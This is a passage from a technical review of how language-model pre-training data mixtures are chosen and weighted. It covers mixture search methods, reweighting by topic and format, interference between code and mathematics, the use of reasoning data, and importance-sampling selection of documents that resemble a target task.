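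The most detailed study of how to set up such a search is *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method that the Allen Institute for AI used for its open Olmo 3 models. The team found that the number of proxy runs needs to grow only in proportion to the number of domains. About 3(m + 1) runs were enough, which is 75 for a corpus with 24 domains. (They also found proxies of 1 million parameters too small to trust.) For each test task i, they fitted a separate curve:

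fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + aᵢ₂p₂ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

The left side is the model's loss on the correct answers to that task. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and aᵢⱼ is negative when domain j helps. As the loss approaches cᵢ, further changes to the mixture make less difference. The team then looked for the mixture with the lowest average loss over 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and general question answering. Because different tasks benefit from different domains, the resulting mixture is a compromise between the tasks.

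An unrestricted search can recommend more of a domain than exists. Olmix therefore caps each weight:

pⱼ ≤ k·Nⱼ / R

The weight of domain j cannot exceed kNⱼ/R, where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in the domain, R is the length of the run in tokens, and k is the largest number of passes the developer will allow. With 10 billion tokens of chemistry, a run of 1 trillion and a limit of four passes, the weight of chemistry cannot exceed 4%. This cap had a large effect on the result. When the team relaxed it, the weight of web pages about software development rose and the weight of pages about literature fell, which suggests that literature had received its weight mostly because the cap limited the weight of better pages. Sedova and colleagues' results suggest that a limit of four passes is too strict for a small domain in a large mixture.

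The search also has to account for errors in its predictions. The mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. The team found a better mixture by adding a penalty for departing from the natural weights, since predictions are less reliable for unusual mixtures.

Even an efficient search takes a lot of compute if the developer has to repeat it, and corpora change constantly as teams add, clean, split and drop datasets. Chen and colleagues proposed reusing the old weights wherever possible. Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the developer adds a fourth. The method treats the first three as a single block with fixed internal proportions, so the search finds only two weights, one for the block and one for the new domain. If the block gets 0.4 and the new domain gets 0.6, the final mixture is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

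They tested this on a sequence of five updates that expanded a corpus from 24 domains to 64. Searching from scratch after every update took 832 proxy runs in total and improved the average loss on the test tasks by 12.2% over the natural mixture. Reusing old weights took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6%. With a similarly small number of runs, searching from scratch improved it by only 10.8%.

Reusing weights works less well when new data serves the same purpose as old data. For example, after the developer adds a large collection of program code, web pages about software development may need less weight relative to other web pages. When the team also recomputed the weight of that topic and the weights of whole sources relative to one another, the improvement rose to 12.0% with 272 runs.

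Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, avoided training a model for each mixture altogether. Their method, DeMix, starts from one base model that has trained on 50 billion tokens of general text. The team made seven copies and trained each on another 30 billion tokens, half of them general and half from one of seven candidate datasets. To imitate a model trained on a mixture with weights α₁ to α₇, they averaged the parameters Θ of the copies:

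Θ_mix ≈ α₁Θ₁ + α₂Θ₂ + … + α₇Θ₇

For a mixture of 60% mathematics and 40% code, each parameter of the merged model is 0.6 times its value in the copy trained on mathematics plus 0.4 times its value in the copy trained on code. The merged model approximates a model trained on the mixture only if the extra training changes the parameters little, so that the effects of different datasets roughly add up. Once the copies exist, making a new merged model requires no training, and testing it takes as much compute as training on about 13 million tokens.

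The team tested whether merged models rank mixtures correctly by training 96 real models on 50 billion tokens of different mixtures. The merged models, which took a total of 211 billion tokens to train, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the real ones. Ordinary proxy runs reached 0.53 with a similar amount of training, and needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82. The merged models were much better at ranking mixtures for mathematics (0.98) than for general language tasks (0.64). The average correlation was only 0.59 among the best quarter of the mixtures, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

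Merged models are good for comparing mixtures but are poor substitutes for trained models. Their mathematics scores were about 68% of the trained models' scores. This fits Harmon and colleagues' failure to repair a specialised coding model by merging it with its general parent. The rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when general text was not included in every copy's training.

The final mixtures differed less than one would expect from the correlations. Li and colleagues ranked each mixture against the 96 real models on general tasks, code and mathematics, and averaged the three ranks. DeMix's best mixture had an average rank of 24, and RegMix's best had 28 with twice the training budget. When the team increased the number of merged models from 224 to 448, DeMix's rank worsened to about 28, perhaps because the search had begun to fit noise. The evidence for the saving in compute is therefore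 stronger than the evidence for the gain in quality.

All these methods find a mixture with small models and apply it to a large one, but the best mixture may change with size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of several sizes on a mixture of mathematics and factual knowledge. Going from small to medium models reduced the loss on mathematics quickly, while the loss on knowledge fell more slowly until the models were larger still. This is consistent with the biographies experiment, in which a model stored random facts only once it had capacity to spare. Their formula for the loss therefore includes model size, M, alongside the weights:

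L = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ)

Each term in the sum covers one underlying kind of text, sᵢ is that kind's share of the training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The team fitted the formula with models of up to 7 billion parameters, then used it to choose a mixture for a 55-billion-parameter model that activates about 1.2 billion parameters for each token. Compared with earlier methods, this halved the resources needed for the search and raised benchmark scores by up to 3%.

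### Dividing the corpus by topic and format

Each weight applies to a whole domain, and the model trains on a random sample of the documents in that domain. Reweighting therefore cannot favor some documents over others in the same domain. The Pile was assembled from separate sources, so it came already divided into domains. A modern web corpus is a single collection of pages without such labels.

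Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, divided 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health, history, and science and technology, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing, and question-and-answer forums. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Knowing a page's topic reveals little about its format. Grouping pages automatically by similarity, the usual alternative, mostly reproduced the topics and missed the formats.

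The team then applied the RegMix procedure to each division, using 512 proxy models of 50 million parameters and targeting the loss on correct answers to two benchmarks, MMLU (school and university knowledge) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). The best mixture for MMLU had much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The best mixture for HellaSwag had more text on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty, and above all more tutorials, a format that includes recipes.

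Combining the divisions gives 576 topic-format pairs, too many to search reliably. Wettig and colleagues instead multiplied the separate topic and format weights. If science gets 20% of the tokens and question-and-answer forums get 10%, then question-and-answer forums about science get 2%.

They also tested the two quality filters used to build FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) and DCLM-Baseline (pages that resemble instructions and explanations). When they combined a filter with a mixture, the mixture determined how many tokens to take from each domain, and the filter selected the best pages within that domain. Each model below has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 29 billion tokens, and all the mixtures were designed to improve scores on both MMLU and HellaSwag.

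| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 34.0 | 51.6 |
| Reweighted by topic | 31.4 | 56.2 | 72.1 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| Reweighted by format | 31.7 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 35.9 | 53.4 |
| Reweighted by both | 32.7 | 60.1 | 73.4 | 38.8 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 42.3 | 54.2 |
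| FineWeb-Edu filter, reweighted by both | 34.2 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 43.3 | 56.2 |
| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 39.8 | 55.1 |
| DCLM filter, reweighted by both | 33.8 | 63.1 | 74.3 | 42.2 | 56.1 |

Reweighting by topic raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, by 6.6 points, but lowered them on HellaSwag by 1.3 points, even though HellaSwag was one of its two targets. Reweighting by format raised scores by 3.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.8 on PIQA, which tests practical common sense, but by only 1.9 on ARC-Challenge. A likely reason is that practical know-how appears in tutorials on every subject. A developer who can adjust only topics can't add tutorials without also adding shop listings and news stories on the same subjects.

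The FineWeb-Edu filter raised MMLU from 30.3 to 34.3, the largest gain on that benchmark. It also lowered HellaSwag from 57.5 to 56.0 and PIQA from 71.3 to 69.9, so choosing pages for their educational value made the model slightly worse at everyday common sense. Reweighting topics and formats within the filtered data raised HellaSwag to 62.5 and PIQA to 73.3, both well above the baseline, while MMLU barely changed, at 34.2.

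The damage therefore came more from the subjects and formats the filter favoured than from filtering itself. If one pass mark applies to the whole corpus, a page about repairing a tap is compared with a page about photosynthesis and usually scores lower. A quota for each domain means the filter compares the repair page only with other pages of its kind, and it can still remove the bad ones.

Wettig and colleagues measured how much of each filter's benefit came from this hidden change in the mixture. They drew random pages from the original corpus, matching the proportions of topics and formats in the filtered data. Matching FineWeb-Edu's proportions reproduced 84% of its average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU. Matching the DCLM filter's proportions reproduced only 35% of its average gain, so most of its benefit came from choosing better pages within each category. A filter that is said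 to improve "quality" may therefore mainly select more text on the subjects that benchmarks cover.

Filtering also changed the training data far more than reweighting did. Perplexity on held-out text was 12.1 for the baseline model, 12.9 for a model trained on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions, and 14.7 for the FineWeb-Edu model.

The average gains in the table favor reweighting because two of the nine benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, are the ones the mixtures targeted. The team fitted the mixtures to questions from these benchmarks that were not in the evaluation, so the models did not benefit from seeing the answers, but the bias remains. Most of the benefit carried over to the other seven benchmarks, where reweighting the FineWeb-Edu data raised the average by 1.6 points, from 56.8 to 58.4, compared with 2.0 points across all nine. It carried over best to benchmarks that resemble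 the targets, such as PIQA. The score fell slightly on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. None of the nine benchmarks tests programming or multi-step mathematics.

### When new proportions stop helping

The experiments so far used short runs, in which the model was still improving at everything. In *daVinci-LLM* (March 2026), Qin, Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and adjusted the mixture along the way. The first stage lasted 6 trillion tokens and used ordinary documents. For the first 4 trillion, the mixture was 68% web text, 10% code and 22% science, including mathematics.

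Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA mostly levelled off within the first trillion tokens. Scores on code and science kept rising through 4 trillion, though more slowly towards the end. In response, the team cut web text to 55% of the mix and raised code to 12% and science to 33%. Code and science scores began to rise faster again, and general-knowledge scores held steady.

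The new proportions may not account for all of the improvement. Qin and colleagues began lowering the learning rate, which they had kept constant until then, at the same point in the run. They did not test the old proportions with the new learning-rate schedule, and changing the schedule made a large difference in Kotha and Liang's experiments.

As progress slowed again near 6 trillion tokens, the team tried a further shift, to 51% web text, 14% code and 35% science and mathematics, but this brought only marginal gains. They also trained another copy of the model from the same checkpoint on a mixture in which 30% of the tokens were questions with worked answers, and it did much better on code and science. They think the model had learned most of what it could from ordinary web pages, code and papers, so exchanging one for another no longer helped. Questions with worked answers set out a problem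 and the steps to its solution, which ordinary documents often leave implicit.

The two mixtures differed in more than the added questions and answers. The unsuccessful one took only 4 percentage points away from web text, while the successful one cut web text to 10% and gave 30% each to code and science. In a separate test, the team held questions and answers at 30% and varied the rest. Mixtures with 60% code and science clearly beat those with 20% or 40%, so proportions still mattered after 6 trillion tokens. A larger shift without any new format might have worked better than the small one, but the team did not report one.

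The new format did bring large gains. Over the last 2 trillion tokens, the model's average score on 19 benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 51.7, and its score on MATH, the set of competition problems, rose from 22.0 to 62.8. The MATH result probably overstates the general improvement, because language models wrote much of the question-and-answer data, and its largest mathematical part is based on problems from existing benchmarks, including MATH itself.

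The share of question-and-answer data that the model could use depended on how far training had progressed. In the first trillion tokens of the second stage, general knowledge scores held up at moderate shares but dropped sharply when the model trained only on questions and answers. Science scores rose with every increase. Code scores fell once the share passed 30%, possibly because only about 26 billion tokens of this data covered code and the model had to repeat them. The team therefore kept the share at 30% for that trillion. In the next trillion, raising it from 30% to 70% improved code scores from 47.2 to 52.4 and science scores from 40.6 to 45.8 after about 420 billion tokens, with no loss of general knowledge.

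## How mathematics, code and general text help or hinder one another

Changing the share of one kind of text in the pre-training data also changes abilities that seem unrelated to it. Adding code makes a model better at programming, but it can also improve the model's arithmetic and weaken its general knowledge.

Adding code to the training data can lower another ability in two ways. Under a fixed token budget, code displaces other text, and the model misses what it would have learned from that text. Training on code can also interfere with the other ability by changing parameters it relies on or using up capacity it needs. A longer training run can restore the displaced text but may not fix the interference.

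### Telling displacement from interference

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran an experiment that can separate the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text. They pre-trained models with 374 million parameters on web text and code in two ways. In the fixed-length runs, the total was always 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the web text. In the longer runs, they trained models on all 132 billion tokens of web text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. If a score falls as code increases in the longer runs, missing text cannot be the reason.

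Scores fell in both kinds of run on several tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the meaning that a group of related words shares, and answering general-knowledge questions. At least part of the harm was therefore interference. Petty and colleagues suspect that a model develops weaker expectations about how language works when language is a smaller share of its training data, even if the amount of language stays the same.

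In both kinds of run, code also helped the models translate sentences into logical formulas and do arithmetic on large numbers. In the fixed-length runs, arithmetic scores peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the tokens, then declined. The longer runs stopped at 50% code, so we can't tell from them whether the decline came from having less text. On a wide range of multiple-choice tasks, more code in the fixed-length runs made the effects more extreme and the largest gains larger, but didn't significantly change the average.

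Interference is probably worse in small models, which have less capacity to share. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes small models trained on text in several encodings. The encodings usually competed for capacity even after the model had learned to translate between them. Averaging over the whole model can also hide interference. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examined reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, on mathematics and question answering. The parameter changes from the two subjects looked unrelated on average, but in some individual parts of the network they consistently pointed in opposite directions.

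### Removing code or mathematics from the corpus

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the effect of removing a whole domain from the training mixture. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and multilingual text. The code domain held only functions and programs that can run on their own, with no comments or surrounding explanations. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and markup such as HTML went into the mixed domain.

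The team trained one model on all seven domains, one without pure code and one without mathematics. All three trained on the same number of tokens, so when the team removed a domain, it increased the others in proportion. The models were mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The paper's training settings imply that each model trained on about 49 million text sequences. At common lengths of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, that is 200 to 400 billion tokens, so each model probably saw only a small part of the 10 trillion tokens.

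Training on pure code greatly improved a model's programming, but its mathematics scores were 14.38% lower, on average, than those of a model trained without it. Most of the loss was on hard problems. Scores fell by 22.64% on MATH and by 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, but rose by 0.4% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Scores on common-sense tests fell slightly, by 2.39% on HellaSwag and 2.11% on PIQA.

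Including mathematics in the training data raised scores on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, by 37.11%. But it lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does with a given input, and by 6.12% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

These figures must be relative changes, not percentage points. The largest was a 71.53% fall on Minerva-Math, where similar models in the paper scored 7 to 18 out of 100, too low to fall by 71.53 points. A relative fall of that size would take a score of 14 down to 4. On the hardest tests, where scores are low, different results on a few questions can therefore produce a large percentage change.

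Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models: two mixtures of experts with fewer experts, and two ordinary models with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters. They conclude that the same pattern holds, but the individual scores support this only in part. (The table of scores also seems to contain misprints.)

| Domain included | Benchmark | Change in the main experiment | With the domain included, the other four models scored |
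|---|---|---|---|
| Pure code | MATH | −22.64% | Lower in all four (on a 500-question subset) |
| Pure code | OlympiadBench | −47.16% | Higher in all four |
| Pure code | Minerva-Math | −71.53% | Lower in two, higher in two |
| Pure code | HellaSwag | −2.39% | Lower in all four |
| Mathematics | CodeForces | +37.11% | Higher in one, equal in two, lower in one |
| Mathematics | CruxEval | −17.30% | Higher in all four |
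| Mathematics | HellaSwag | −2.94% | Lower in three, unclear in one |

Training on pure code also reduced mathematical ability in the other models, but the reduction looks smaller, at about 3% to 6% when averaged over the listed scores. The small loss in common sense recurred too. The finding that training on mathematics harms reasoning about code did not recur, since CruxEval scores rose every time, and the large gain on CodeForces appeared in only one of the four models.

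The experiment also cannot separate displacement from interference, because removing code increased the share of mathematics. Suppose code made up 20% of the mixture and mathematics 10%. Removing code would raise mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more mathematics training, and that alone could improve the scores. Zhao and colleagues also recorded which experts handled each kind of test question. Removing code changed the routing of both mathematics and programming questions, which suggests that the two domains share parts of the network but doesn't show that this sharing caused the lower scores.

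### Why earlier studies found that code helps reasoning

Many developers add code to the training data of general-purpose models partly because they expect it to improve reasoning. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters, one trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the other on the same amount of text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained with code did better on all four tests of general reasoning. Its accuracy was 36.1% on analogies, compared with 32.2% for the text-only model, and 28.7% on legal questions, compared with 27.0%. The two models barely differed on science.

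On the fourth test, logic, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 40.9%. Those scores match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so the gain may be a single question. As Petty and colleagues point out, the model with code also trained on more tokens, about 42 billion compared with about 26.5 billion, because the code was added without removing any text.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 470-million-parameter models on a fixed budget of 200 billion tokens, varying the share of code. Language reasoning was best at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with no code (all their differences are relative). It stayed above the text-only level up to 75% code, but fell 18.3% below it with only code. World knowledge was 3.4% lower at 25% code and 31% lower at 75%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares existing models, similarly finds that the best share of code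 for language reasoning is 15% to 25%.

Much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues comes from what each team counted as code. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup languages and, in some experiments, notebooks and threads from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. They removed all GitHub and StackExchange data from their text-only baseline, so it lost explanations of code as well as code. Zhao and colleagues kept mixed text in the training data for both of their models, so they measured what pure code adds to a corpus that already has plenty of technical explanation.

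One of Aryabumi and colleagues' own experiments supports this account. When they replaced 15% of a code-only model's training data with material such as notebooks and StackExchange threads, language reasoning improved by 6.3% but programming got 9.4% worse. However, replacing 10% of the code with synthetic Python problems that had verified solutions improved language reasoning by 9%, so the quality of the code also matters and mixed text can't be the whole explanation.

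*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also shows that the effect of adding code depends on what the corpus already contains. Replacing up to half of the web text with Python did not lower scores on language tasks. With a web corpus filtered to remove code, the Python also greatly improved models' ability to keep track of changing situations in a story. The improvement was less clear with a web corpus that still contained some code.

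The studies also tested different kinds of reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues used 11 language benchmarks, which covered skills such as answering questions, completing sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues tested mathematics, whereas Zhao and colleagues found their largest losses on advanced mathematics.

Whether code helps with mathematics depends heavily on what data it replaces. Petty and colleagues found that code improved arithmetic, but in their fixed-length runs it replaced ordinary web pages, which contain little mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues removed code, a dedicated mathematics corpus filled part of the freed space.

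### Replacing mathematics text with better-structured mathematics text

If clear structure explains much of the benefit attributed to code, a developer might get that benefit directly from mathematics text. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing which mathematics documents the model trained on while keeping the share of mathematics the same. This is the clearest example of curation among their experiments, because it neither added a dataset nor took training tokens from another domain.

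To find structured documents, the team trained FastText, a small and fast text classifier, to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text. They then ran it on the mathematics corpus and selected the documents that scored above a threshold, which resembled code in form. A typical one divides a problem into labelled steps, derives intermediate results and ends with a check. The team called these documents "cognitive scaffolds" and replaced part of the other mathematics text with them.

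Average performance in mathematics rose by 17.56%, with the largest gains on difficult tests (47.78% on OlympiadBench, 30.05% on College Math and 23.17% on MATH). But scores fell by 6.29% on GSM8K and by 2.00% on CMath, a Chinese test of school mathematics. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

The losses show that displacement can happen within a single domain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal structure hinders the model on simple problems it could solve directly in plain language. Another possibility is that the new documents replaced short, informal solutions, which are closer to what the easy tests require. A developer who wants both abilities would need to keep some of each kind of document.

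It is less clear which feature of the selected documents caused the gains. The classifier was 97% accurate at separating code from web text, but this does not show how well it recognises good reasoning. The selected documents averaged 4.4 steps, compared with 3.4 in the original MATH corpus, but they were also more than five times as long and indented far more often. A comparison with equally long documents in plain paragraphs would help to separate the effect of structure from that of length. The team tried only one level of replacement and reported results for only one model. A language model could also produce structured text by rewriting ordinary mathematics pages.

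### Estimating how domains interact

Removing one domain at a time cannot show whether two domains work better together than apart. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tried to estimate this effect from 52 models that other teams had released, ranging from 70 million to 20 billion parameters, instead of training many small models as RegMix does. They sorted the models' training data into eight domains and compared the models' results on 11 benchmarks.

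They started from a standard formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of data:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that remains however large both become, and β describes how quickly extra data reduces the loss. This formula treats all tokens alike, so the team multiplied the last term by a factor for each domain k:

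(uₖ·D)^(−γₖ·uₖ)

Here uₖ is the domain's share of the tokens, so uₖ·D is the number of tokens from that domain. The coefficient γₖ is positive if the domain reduces the loss on a given benchmark faster than average text does, and negative if more slowly. For HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the estimates of γₖ were +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code and −0.90 for books.

Interactions between pairs of domains enter as "bonus tokens". In the data term, the team replaced D with an effective amount of data:

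log D_eff = log D + Σ (γⱼ + γₖ)·σⱼₖ·sⱼₖ

The sum covers every pair of domains j and k. The coefficient σⱼₖ measures how well the two work together, and sⱼₖ is roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens in the scarcer one. A pair's term disappears if either domain is missing. If σ is 2.4 and the two γ values add up to 0.1 on some benchmark, doubling the scarcer domain multiplies the effective data by 2^0.24, or about 1.18, through this term alone. If the γ values have a negative sum, the same pair lowers the effective data for that benchmark.

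The strongest positive interactions were between code and science (σ = 2.55) and between code and mathematics (σ = 2.40). Mathematics and books had the clearest negative interaction. Hamidieh and colleagues describe these estimates as associations because the models differed in many ways besides their data. The mixtures also varied less than the number of domains suggests, with two underlying patterns accounting for 95% of the variation. Mathematics never made up more than a few per cent of any mixture.

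The evidence is much stronger for the separate domain effects than for the interactions. The formula without domains explained 41% of the variation in HumanEval results among models left out of the fitting, and adding the γ terms raised this to 92%. Across all benchmarks, also adding the interactions raised the median variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%.

The team then trained small models, with 30 million and 150 million parameters, on mixtures that the formula predicted would be best or worst for three benchmarks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. For programming, this was an easy test, because the predicted best mixture was mostly mathematics and code and the predicted worst was mostly books and encyclopedia text. A mixture with equal shares was harder to beat, and at the smaller model size it did better than the predicted best mixture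 on a test of following instructions. These experiments used only the γ terms, so they did not test the interactions.

The positive result for code and mathematics only seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. The 52 models were trained on very little mathematics, and most were trained mainly on web pages, so more code usually meant less web text. Even so, code made up only 2% of the formula's best mixture for arithmetic (GSM8K), compared with 50% for mathematics and 40% for encyclopedia text.

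### How much reasoning data to use, and when

Worked solutions compete with other text even within mathematics. They show how to combine facts, but a collection of them may use only some of the facts a model needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied this balance first in an invented world where each fact links one entity to another through a relation. Their models trained on every fact separately, but only some of the facts also appeared in chains of reasoning. The test used chains containing facts absent from the training chains. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains gave better results than training on either alone.

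For a simplified model, the team derived the best weight to give the single facts:

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L·(1 − q)

L is the number of steps in each chain, and q is the fraction of facts that the chains leave out. (This β is unrelated to the one in the previous formulas.) If half the facts are left out, chains of two steps give z = 1 and a weight of 0.5, and chains of four steps give z = 2 and a weight of about 0.58. Longer chains therefore require more single facts. Intuitively, each long chain uses more of the training budget, so it matters more to cover the facts elsewhere using less of it.

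The team also pre-trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, mixing web text from FineMath with 277 million tokens of worked solutions from the MathLake dataset. The table shows the loss on solutions to GSM8K problems.

| Share of worked solutions | Passes over them | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 1.674 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
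| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

A 10% share of reasoning text brought nearly all the benefit, but at 50% the benefit had almost disappeared. Each increase in the share also added passes over the same text, so the experiment cannot show whether the decline came from too much reasoning text or too much repetition. The best result came at about seven passes, close to the five that Li, Gu and colleagues found best for mathematics. The model trained only on worked solutions overfitted badly.

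Huang and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the solutions and the number of distinct ones, keeping the amount of reasoning text fixed at each share. They report that the results agree with their theory that harder or more varied solutions call for more general text. They compared only shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, so this is weak evidence for a trend. Variety can matter in its own right. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model pre-trained on a large and diverse set of reasoning data scored 9.09 points higher on average than one pre-trained on a smaller, less diverse set. The gains were largest in mathematics, science and code, while common-sense scores changed little.

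Huang and colleagues tested when to introduce worked solutions by training models for 10,000 steps and varying when the solutions first appeared. Solutions always made up 20% of the total tokens, so a later start meant a higher share in the remaining text. Starting immediately gave the lowest loss, 1.744. Waiting 4,000 steps, after which solutions made up a third of the text, raised the loss only to 1.771. Waiting 8,000 steps raised it to 2.411, but the last 2,000 steps of that run contained only worked solutions, so the lack of general text at the end may have contributed to the increase as much as the delay did.

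This result does not rule out giving reasoning data a larger share late in training, as Qin and colleagues did successfully. Their mixture always included at least 30% other text, whereas Huang and colleagues' most delayed run ended with no other text.

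## Selecting documents that resemble a target task

Zhao and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by selecting pages that resembled code. A developer can similarly select documents that resemble any task, given a sample of it such as a few thousand exam questions or a few million tokens of medical papers. The sample is far too small to pre-train on, but the developer can use it to find the parts of a general corpus that are worth training on.

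### From a small sample to a training mixture

Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, describe a method from Apple called CRISP. It divides the general corpus into clusters of text with similar meaning, then compares how common each cluster is in the corpus and in the target sample. The ratio is the cluster's importance weight:

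w(c) = P(c | target) / P(c | general)

P(c | target) is the share of the target sample that falls in cluster c, and P(c | general) is the cluster's share of the general corpus. A weight of 10 means this kind of text is ten times as common in the target sample as in the general corpus.

The weight follows from the developer's goal, which is a low loss on the target. If L(c) is the model's average loss on text from cluster c, its loss on the target is:

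L(target) = Σ P(c | target) · L(c)

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(c | general) leaves the total unchanged:

L(target) = Σ P(c | general) · w(c) · L(c)

The second line is an average over the general corpus in which each cluster counts w(c) times as much as usual. A developer can therefore lower the loss on the target by training only on general text, if the clusters have the right weights.

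This holds only if L(c) is the same for target text and general text. CRISP therefore assumes that text within a cluster has the same distribution in both sets, or P(x | c, target) = P(x | c, general) for any text x. Suppose the target text in a cluster about drug doses comes from clinical trials, while the general text is mostly pharmacy adverts. For that cluster, CRISP would train the model mostly on adverts. The advantage is that the developer needs the small sample only to estimate the clusters' shares, and the large corpus supplies all the training text.

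The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the general corpus into passages of 1,024 tokens. Use a small language model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group the embeddings into clusters.
2. Assign the target text to the same clusters and count the share in each.
3. For every training example, draw a cluster at random according to the target's shares, then draw a random general passage from that cluster.
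4. Train on these passages in the usual way.

Drawing clusters in the target's proportions replaces weights in the training loss. It has the same effect on average, and it makes training steadier than multiplying the loss on a few rare passages by a large number.

### A worked example

Suppose a general corpus of 1 trillion tokens has three clusters, and the developer wants to train on 120 billion tokens.

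| Cluster | General share | Target share | Weight | Tokens drawn | Tokens available | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pages | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 12 billion | 900 billion | 0.013 |
| Popular science | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 36 billion | 90 billion | 0.4 |
| Chemistry | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 | 72 billion | 10 billion | 7.2 |

Chemistry makes up only 1% of the corpus but 60% of the training tokens, so the model is trained on it about seven times. The number of passes over a cluster is its weight times the length of the run divided by the size of the corpus, which here is 60 × 0.12 = 7.2. Sedova and colleagues' results suggest that a model can benefit from that much repetition when the rest of the text is new.

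A larger corpus reduces the repetition. Grangier and colleagues used a web corpus of 34.6 trillion tokens, and the same run would use only about a fifth of its chemistry cluster. When they cut the corpus to 120 billion tokens and selected text for MMLU, the model saw each passage 22.5 times on average, and selection stopped helping about a quarter of the way through training.

The number of clusters also matters. If there are too few, each cluster mixes different kinds of text, so its documents can't be assumed to be alike, and if there are too many, the sample is too small to estimate each cluster's share reliably. On ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC science questions, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 58.4% without selection. Selection raised this to 65.2% with 64 clusters and 71.2% with about 260,000, but to only 62.3% with 16.7 million.

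### An earlier version that counts words

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, had already applied importance weights to individual documents. Their method, DSIR, counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. If word or pair j appears nⱼ times in a document, and its shares of the target and general text are pⱼ and qⱼ, the document's weight is:

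w = (p₁/q₁)^n₁ · (p₂/q₂)^n₂ · …

One word that is 20 times as common in the target as in the raw data and another that is 5 times as common together multiply a document's weight by 100. To save memory, DSIR sorts all words and word pairs into 10,000 groups and compares the frequencies of the groups. It then draws documents at random without repeats, favoring those with high weights. On one machine with 96 processor cores, it selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours.

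Xie and colleagues used DSIR to choose text for continued pre-training of RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. Across eight tasks, including sorting scientific papers and film reviews, the average score was 83.8 with DSIR, 83.5 with datasets assembled by experts, and 82.6 with random text. The difference between DSIR and the expert datasets is too small to mean much, but DSIR is useful because it requires far less work. The choice of target mattered more, as scores fell by 6% on average when the team used text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks.

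Word counts miss documents that express the same thing in different words. Grangier and colleagues did not compare CRISP with DSIR, but they tried clustering by word statistics instead of embeddings. With 260,000 clusters, the score on ARC-Easy fell from 71.2% with embeddings to 66.5% with word statistics.

### Selected text compared with specialist data

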